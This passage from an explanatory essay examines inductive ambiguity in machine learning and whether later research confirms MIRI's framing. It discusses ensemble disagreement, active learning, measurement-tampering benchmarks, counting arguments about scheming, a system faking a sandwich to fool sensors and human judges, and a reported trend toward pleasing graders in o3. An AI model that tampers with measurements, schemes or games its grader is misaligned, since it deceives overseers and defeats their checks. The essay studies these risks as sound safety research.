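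Training the models in an ensemble to differ might make their disagreement more useful for detecting new kinds of data. *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) reports that the models in ordinary ensembles are often so similar that their disagreement detects such data less well than the uncertainty of their averaged prediction does. In ensembles trained to be diverse, disagreement was the better signal.

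Methods that rely on disagreement between models can't correct an error that every model makes. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) illustrates this limit with a method that has the opposite goal of making models agree. A *Rashomon set* is the set of all models that predict about equally well. If its members agree, a person's loan, for example, doesn't depend on which model the bank uses. The procedure finds two models that disagree, checks which is worse on held-out labels, and corrects it. This often brought disagreement close to zero, but it couldn't correct a bias common to all the models, because they never disagreed there.

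They added a second procedure for that case, which compares each model's predictions with the labels of similar held-out examples and shifts the predictions if they err consistently in one direction. This works when the held-out labels expose the error, which they would not do in the tank story. This line of work is also in some tension with MIRI's. Reconciling the models makes decisions more consistent, but if they disagreed because the data left a question open, it also removes the only sign that someone should have asked that question.

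### Pretrained models that choose their own questions

A learner may not need a set of hypotheses. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) studied "task ambiguity", which is very close to inductive ambiguity. In their example, the training data contain only red squares and blue circles, so the data don't determine how to classify a blue square.

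Their method fine-tunes a single pretrained model on a few labelled examples, obtains labels for the examples about which the model is least confident, adds them to the training set, and repeats. Yudkowsky expected this conventional technique to produce a series of grey pixel fields, but on Waterbirds it mostly didn't. It selected mismatched pictures for labelling, such as a waterbird on land, far more often than random selection would have.

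| Data set | Gain in accuracy over random selection | Reduction in labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 11 points | 5 times |
| Animals photographed by automatic cameras | 9 points | 1.8 times |
| People near trees or buildings | 2 points | 1.6 times |
| Amazon reviews by new reviewers | 1 point | 1.3 times |

Networks without pretraining did no better when trained on examples they selected than on random ones, and sometimes did worse. Tamkin and colleagues found that a linear classifier could separate the types of bird and background much more easily in the pretrained networks, and suggest that this explains the difference.

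Suppose a network adds a score of 3 for the background to a score of 2 for the bird. When the two cues agree, the total is 5 and the network is 99% confident. When they conflict, the total is 1 and its confidence drops to 73%, so the mismatched picture goes to the front of the queue. A network that has learned only the background gives a score of 3 either way, so its confidence doesn't distinguish mismatched pictures from the rest. Shah and colleagues' networks behaved this way with digits and vehicles. Yudkowsky's prediction was probably right for a learner with one concept, but not for one that already had several and weighed them together.

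The test's weakness is that the background matches the bird in only 95% of the Waterbirds training pictures. The few mismatched examples could have taught the network to give the bird some weight before it requested any labels. DivDis was tested on a harder version, with no mismatched pictures among the labelled ones. Both approaches need mismatched pictures in the unlabelled pool, because a learner can only request labels for pictures in that pool.

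Later results on pretraining are mixed. *Plex* (2022) reports that large pretrained image models needed roughly 20% to 30% fewer labels when they chose the examples, with the larger reduction after pretraining on the larger collection. These were standard classification tasks, not tests of ambiguity. *Towards General and Efficient Active Learning* (2021) describes a setup in which a pretrained model picked the examples for an older selection method, and a different network then learned from them from scratch. Pretraining led to worse examples at most of the sample sizes tested, possibly because examples useful to one network may be of little use to another with different features.

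### Measurement tampering and use outside the laboratory

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces benchmarks for language models that look like a natural next test. In one of them, each example is a short program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that initially holds a diamond. Three measurements then check whether the vault's contents have the right shine, hardness and name. The measurements are always correct in the trusted examples, but in the untrusted ones the program sometimes fakes all three after the diamond is gone.

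Two rules, "the diamond is in the vault" and "all three measurements report a diamond," fit the trusted examples perfectly. The untrusted examples include cases where the rules conflict, but no labels showing whether the diamond is there. Lee and colleagues designed DivDis for this situation, and a detector of inductive ambiguity ought to find both rules.

The main techniques Roger and colleagues tested were fine-tuning on the trusted examples and several ways of reading the truth from a model's internal activations, not diverse-hypothesis training. One technique trains a detector on programs whose measurements contradict each other, as a sign of failed tampering. In the diamond task, four techniques performed nearly as well as a detector trained on the true labels. In a more realistic task, judging whether a program is correct when its tests pass, none clearly improved on the simplest baselines.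 The researchers suggested combining several detectors for extra caution, but these would be variations of whichever techniques worked best, not models trained to disagree.

The proportions in the diamond data suggest that DivDis and D-BAT would struggle there without changes. All three measurements are fake in 10% of the untrusted training examples, and the two rules agree on nearly all the rest, so the spurious ratio is about 0.9, far from both 0 and 0.5. Selecting examples by their measurements could lower the ratio only to about 0.8, because even among examples in which all three indicate a diamond, only one in five is fake. Real tampering might well be rarer, which would push the ratio closer to 1.

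There is little evidence from language models. HyRe doesn't train its heads to disagree, and Yunis's more varied ensembles brought no significant improvement. None of the experiments on diverse-hypothesis training described here took place in a deployed system. Rubinstein and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the approach had remained "a lab-bound concept", and blamed the computation needed to compare every pair of models and the need for a separate set of unfamiliar data.

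## Whether the findings confirm the problem MIRI described

Most of the researchers whose experiments bear on inductive ambiguity were not trying to test MIRI's claims. Their findings may still confirm the problem MIRI described, but people can object that MIRI deserves little credit, because philosophers and statisticians had described the same ambiguity decades earlier. They can also object that failures of image classifiers are weak evidence about the far more capable systems MIRI was worried about.

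### An old problem and a new request

The main argument for giving MIRI credit is that it described the problem before these studies appeared, which deserves more credit than fitting a diagnosis to their results afterwards. Soares and Fallenstein described ambiguity identification in 2014, and in 2016 Taylor and colleagues wrote that classifiers should be expected to settle on very simple boundaries. The pneumonia and texture studies appeared in 2018, and the experiments with BERT and with digits above vehicles followed in 2019 and 2020.

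MIRI deserves less credit for the claim that learners give no warning, because this was already known. Taylor and colleagues described neural networks as "notoriously overconfident" and cited papers from 2014 and 2015 that had shown it.

The ambiguity is much older. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an object "grue" if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions equally well, but they predict different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

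The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made a similar point about learning programs in 1980. Suppose there are only ten possible tank pictures, and a person has labelled six of them. The other four could have any labels, so 2⁴ = 16 rules fit. For each unlabelled picture, eight of those rules give "Soviet" and eight give "American". A learner with no preference among the rules therefore has no basis for classifying a new picture. It needs an inductive bias, which can't come from the labels.

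In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman named the "Rashomon effect" after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of thirty for a statistical model, and several of them may predict almost equally well yet imply quite different explanations of the data.

Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that shortcut learning was not new. They listed earlier names for it, including dataset bias, the tank legend and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the questioner's unconscious movements.

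So the idea that data can fit several rules predates MIRI. Goodman and Mitchell were concerned with how a learner could justify preferring one rule, whereas MIRI wanted the learner to notice that the choice was open and refer it to a person. This too had a precedent in active learning, the study of learners that choose which examples a person should label. But Taylor and colleagues pointed out that active learning usually assumed either a very simple set of hypotheses or new cases that resembled the old ones, and they wanted methods that needed neither assumption.

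Amodei and colleagues also posed this technical challenge in 2016. Their agenda and MIRI's from the same year were not fully independent, since some of MIRI's topics came out of conversations with Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the Amodei agenda. MIRI's first version dates from 2014.

### What the later papers cite

If MIRI's work had led to the later research, the reference lists should show some sign of it. The table covers three influential papers and the paper on the coin-seeking agent.

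| Paper | Cites MIRI | Cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Cites work on Rashomon sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| D'Amour and colleagues, on underspecification | No | No | Yes |
| Geirhos and colleagues, on shortcut learning | No | Yes | No |
| Lee and colleagues, on DivDis | No | No | Yes |
| *CoinRun*, on ACE | Yes | Yes | No |

The three influential papers do not present their work as an answer to MIRI's problem. MIRI's work may have influenced them without being cited, but there is no positive evidence that it did. A shared source may be a simpler explanation for the similarity between DivDis and MIRI's proposal. Both Lee and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues cite Steve Hanneke's theory of active learning, which analyses how often hypotheses that fit the data disagree.

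This lack of influence makes the findings better evidence, because researchers who had set out to prove MIRI right might have looked only for examples that supported its view. D'Amour and colleagues were trying to explain why models that pass their tests fail when deployed, and they reached a similar diagnosis.

*CoinRun* does connect the two lines of work. It discusses a tank classifier that relies on the weather, attributes such failures to training data that don't determine the intended goal, and cites both the research on simplicity bias and DivDis. But it cites Soares and Fallenstein only for what "aligning AI" means. Its lead author, Stuart Armstrong, was already part of the same research community, and MIRI's 2016 agenda cites a 2015 work of his. The paper therefore continues the safety researchers' own thinking and is only weak evidence that other machine-learning researchers accepted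 MIRI's account.

The proposed remedies also differ from MIRI's. D'Amour and colleagues want engineers to write stress tests for each application and add constraints based on expert knowledge. Geirhos and colleagues want routine tests on unfamiliar data and a better understanding of what makes a rule easy to learn. Both remedies rely on people to find the ambiguity, whereas MIRI wanted the learner to find it. Of the three influential papers, only the DivDis paper describes a learner that requests labels to resolve the ambiguity.

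One further result from D'Amour and colleagues does favour choosing among hypotheses, as MIRI proposed, over blending them. They averaged the predictions of their 50 copies of ResNet-50. On ordinary photographs, averaging a few copies was enough to beat the best single copy, but on pixelated photographs even averaging all 50 was not. When some models have learned a bad rule, that rule still affects the average.

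### Whether more capable systems have the same problem

An image classifier can't plan or model what its trainer wants. A more capable system might have more trouble with ambiguity or less. On the Arbital page, Christiano objects that a good reasoner could predict what people would say about a new case, which is a reason to expect less trouble.

Taylor and colleagues give a reason to expect more of these failures as systems improve, because a more capable system can find more strategies that satisfy the training signal, and many of them are unwanted. Suppose developers reward a system for its score in a video game. A weak system can raise its score only by playing well, but a stronger one may find a glitch that gives a huge score, and it will then ignore the parts of the game the developers cared about.

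Experiments on small classifiers measure neither of these effects. People have often relied on a more general argument about numbers to extend the experiments' results to capable systems.

### The counting argument

*Counting arguments in AI safety* sets out the general form of a counting argument. If a process draws from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, the result will probably be an X. When the argument is applied to AI, the Xs are all the goals that would produce good behaviour in training, and the Ys are the few that people intended. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discussed a version about *scheming*, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.

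Mitchell's arithmetic makes the argument look strong. With 20 unlabelled cases and two possible answers for each, 2²⁰ rules fit the training data, or just over a million. Only one is right about every case, so a learner that picked a rule at random would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of picking it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning wrongly predicts that neural networks almost always *overfit*, meaning that they memorise their training data and fail on anything new. The prediction follows because nearly all the rules that fit a training set do badly on held-out examples. With two equally common classes, a randomly drawn rule would get about half the held-out pictures right, but trained networks usually do far better. Belrose and Pope attribute the mistake to the principle of indifference, which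 assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing is known to favour one.

Some readers objected that overfitting is rare today because engineers worked for years to find methods that avoid it, so its rarity doesn't show that people were wrong to expect it. Nobody has yet done the same work for scheming. This is a fair reason to take less comfort from the comparison with overfitting, but it doesn't justify the assumption of a random draw.

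Other defenders drop the assumption that all goals are equally likely and make a looser argument, which Carlsmith himself prefers. They argue that nobody knows which goals training favours and many of the candidates are bad, so the bad ones deserve some serious weight. Belrose replied in a comment that the counting argument fails without the principle of indifference. That seems too quick, because someone who doesn't know which way training is biased can reasonably worry about it, although the number of bad goals then adds little to the worry. In a reply to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* on the Alignment Forum, a critic complained that the essay had misunderstood the stronger forms of the argument.

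### A bias that picks the wrong rule every time

Counting can work if we count settings of the learner instead of rules. Suppose n bits describe everything training can adjust, and a rule fixes k of them. The other n − k bits can take any value, so 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ settings produce that rule. A rule that fixes ten fewer bits has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many settings. A random draw of settings is therefore heavily biased towards simple rules. Scimeca and colleagues gave roughly this explanation for their networks' preference for colour.

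Suppose the brightness rule needs ten fewer bits than the hull rule, and no other rules compete. A single training run learns brightness with probability 1,024/1,025. If an engineer trained a hundred copies, all of them would learn brightness with probability (1,024/1,025)¹⁰⁰, or about 91%. Chance barely affects the result, which is still wrong. If the hull rule were ten bits shorter instead, the same bias toward shorter rules would make training succeed just as reliably.

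The earlier experiments show both patterns. The BERT copies varied widely on swapped sentences, which looks random, but all of them failed on passives.

This distinction was central to an online exchange in 2025 and 2026 about a MIRI analogy, in which the training data are a teal shape and the AI is a black shape grown to fit it. Many black shapes fit the teal one equally well, so the developers probably won't get the one they had in mind. A critic who shared MIRI's alarm about superintelligence still thought this was a bad explanation, because it leaves out the bias towards simple functions. He thought that training may be quite predictable, and that the problem is that people don't know in advance which data would produce the behaviour they want.

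The analogy's defenders accepted that the bias exists but doubted it was strong enough to solve the problem. They also asked why the simplest function that fits the data should be safe for people, though the critic had not claimed it would be. By the end, the two sides mostly disagreed about how predictable training is.

The critic's evidence for predictability included a finding that paths of consistently low error can connect the results of separate training runs, which suggests that the runs are not very different. Among the BERT copies, however, such paths mostly connected those that relied on the same kind of rule, so at least in that case, separate runs did reach different solutions.

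If training reliably favors one kind of solution instead of picking among them at random, the counting argument is weaker. But MIRI's detection problem is harder, because retrained copies will share the same bias and comparing them won't reveal the ambiguity.

### When the person's answer favours the wrong rule

All the methods that involve asking questions depend on the answers being helpful. Christiano later described a case in which they aren't, comparing a model that answers questions honestly with one that predicts what a person would say.

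An example from Taylor and colleagues shows the difficulty. Developers want a system to put food in a room. They train it on readings from a camera and a scale, with labels from people who judge whether there is food. The system could instead make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one from every angle the camera and the people can see.

| What is in the room | Honest answer to "Is there food?" | What the person would say |
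|---|---|---|
| A sandwich | Yes | Yes |
| Nothing | No | No |
| A poor imitation | No | No |
| A perfect-looking imitation | No | Yes |

The first three cases fit both rules. The rules disagree on the fourth, so a learner looking for ambiguity would ask about that one. The person looks at the imitation and answers "yes". A KWIK learner discards every hypothesis that a label contradicts, so it would then discard the honest rule.

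This problem is not limited to one example. Let h(x) be the honest answer in case x, and p(x) the answer the person would give. A question can separate the two rules only where h(x) and p(x) differ, and in those cases the person replies p(x) by definition. Every informative question therefore provides evidence against the honest rule.

The person could investigate before replying, for instance by tasting the sandwich, and that would correct the label in this case. But the rival rule then becomes "predict what the person would say after tasting it", and the two rules still differ wherever tasting fails to reveal a deception. Taylor and colleagues doubted that ever more elaborate sensors would be enough for highly capable systems.

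One could also ask the person which rule they meant. Nearly everyone would choose honesty, so this ambiguity is easy to settle in words, but it is hard to connect those words to the right hypothesis inside the machine. ACE presented the choice by showing a typical high-reward image for each candidate goal, and a real sandwich and a perfect imitation would give the same image. A written description of each hypothesis would help only if the person could check that it was true.

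Christiano compared the complexity of the two rules to judge which one training would produce by default. An honest model has to translate its own representation of the world into human concepts, and that translation could be complex. For example, the model might classify plants without a category for trees. A model that predicts what people would conclude doesn't need this translation. It predicts what the camera would show, then what a person would conclude from that. Christiano feared that this second rule might be simpler, but he said he was not very confident in the argument.

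Christiano also considered ways to favour honesty. If someone turns the perfect imitation slightly, so that a flaw shows, the person's answer jumps from "yes" to "no" even though almost nothing in the room has changed, whereas the honest answer is "no" throughout. Training might penalise such jumps, but he could not find a way to make that work, because it is hard to say what counts as a small change inside the model's picture of the world.

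The benchmarks for measurement tampering have the same structure, and so does the choice between serving a user and pleasing a grader. MIRI at least partly anticipated this. Its 2016 agenda includes the sandwich example under a separate heading, about goals defined by the state of the world instead of by sensor readings. Inductive ambiguity identification was never meant to solve all of value learning, and it couldn't, partly because a system in this case could detect the ambiguity perfectly, ask the right question, and still learn the wrong thing from a sincere answer.

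### Whether broad pretraining settles the question

Some researchers think that scale removes much of the problem. A large language model learns from a wide range of human writing, which describes helpfulness, honesty and harm from many angles. Developers then only have to direct the model to concepts it already has, rather than convey them through a few labelled examples.

Supporters of this view point out that developers now often let a language model, instead of people, judge which of two answers is better. Training on those judgements should go wrong quickly if pretraining had left the idea of a good answer badly underdetermined, yet it produces useful assistants. Supporters also cite evidence that networks trained on different data can develop internal representations similar enough for one network to use another's. The Waterbirds experiments offer some support too, since only the pretrained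 networks picked out the mismatched birds for labelling.

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that more data would not be enough. They wrote that shortcuts were "by no means disappearing" from larger data sets, because systematic biases survive even in very large and varied collections. They also cited the no-free-lunch theorems, under which no method does better than any other when averaged over every possible problem. Their observation about data predates today's language models and needs fresh evidence. The theorems prove less than they seem to, because real learners don't face every possible problem equally often. They do imply that success has to come partly from assumptions that suit the world, and pretraining may be a good way to acquire those assumptions.

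A stronger objection is that a model can have the right concept without using it. The model fine-tuned on old bird names surely had the concept of an outdated name, but it instead took on a 19th-century persona, which it could also draw from pretraining. Broad knowledge makes the intended hypothesis more likely to be available, which was the hardest part of Yudkowsky's problem, but it also supplies many competing hypotheses that a small classifier could never represent.

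The two sides are closer on pretraining than the argument suggests. The critic replying under *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* thought deception unlikely in models that only learn to predict text, and worried more about the training that follows. The critic of the teal and black shapes was much more impressed by pretraining, but also expected the danger to grow as models gain more of their abilities from reinforcement learning and as AI systems train one another on data that nobody has time to read. The evidence from that later stage is still thin and mixed, since a trend towards pleasing the grader appeared in o3 but not in Olmo 3.

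Scale helps least with honest answering. Text records what people have said about the world, including their mistakes. Predicting it well requires extensive knowledge of both the world and what people believe. More text improves both kinds of knowledge, so a larger model would be better both at giving the honest answer about the sandwich and at predicting the person's mistake.
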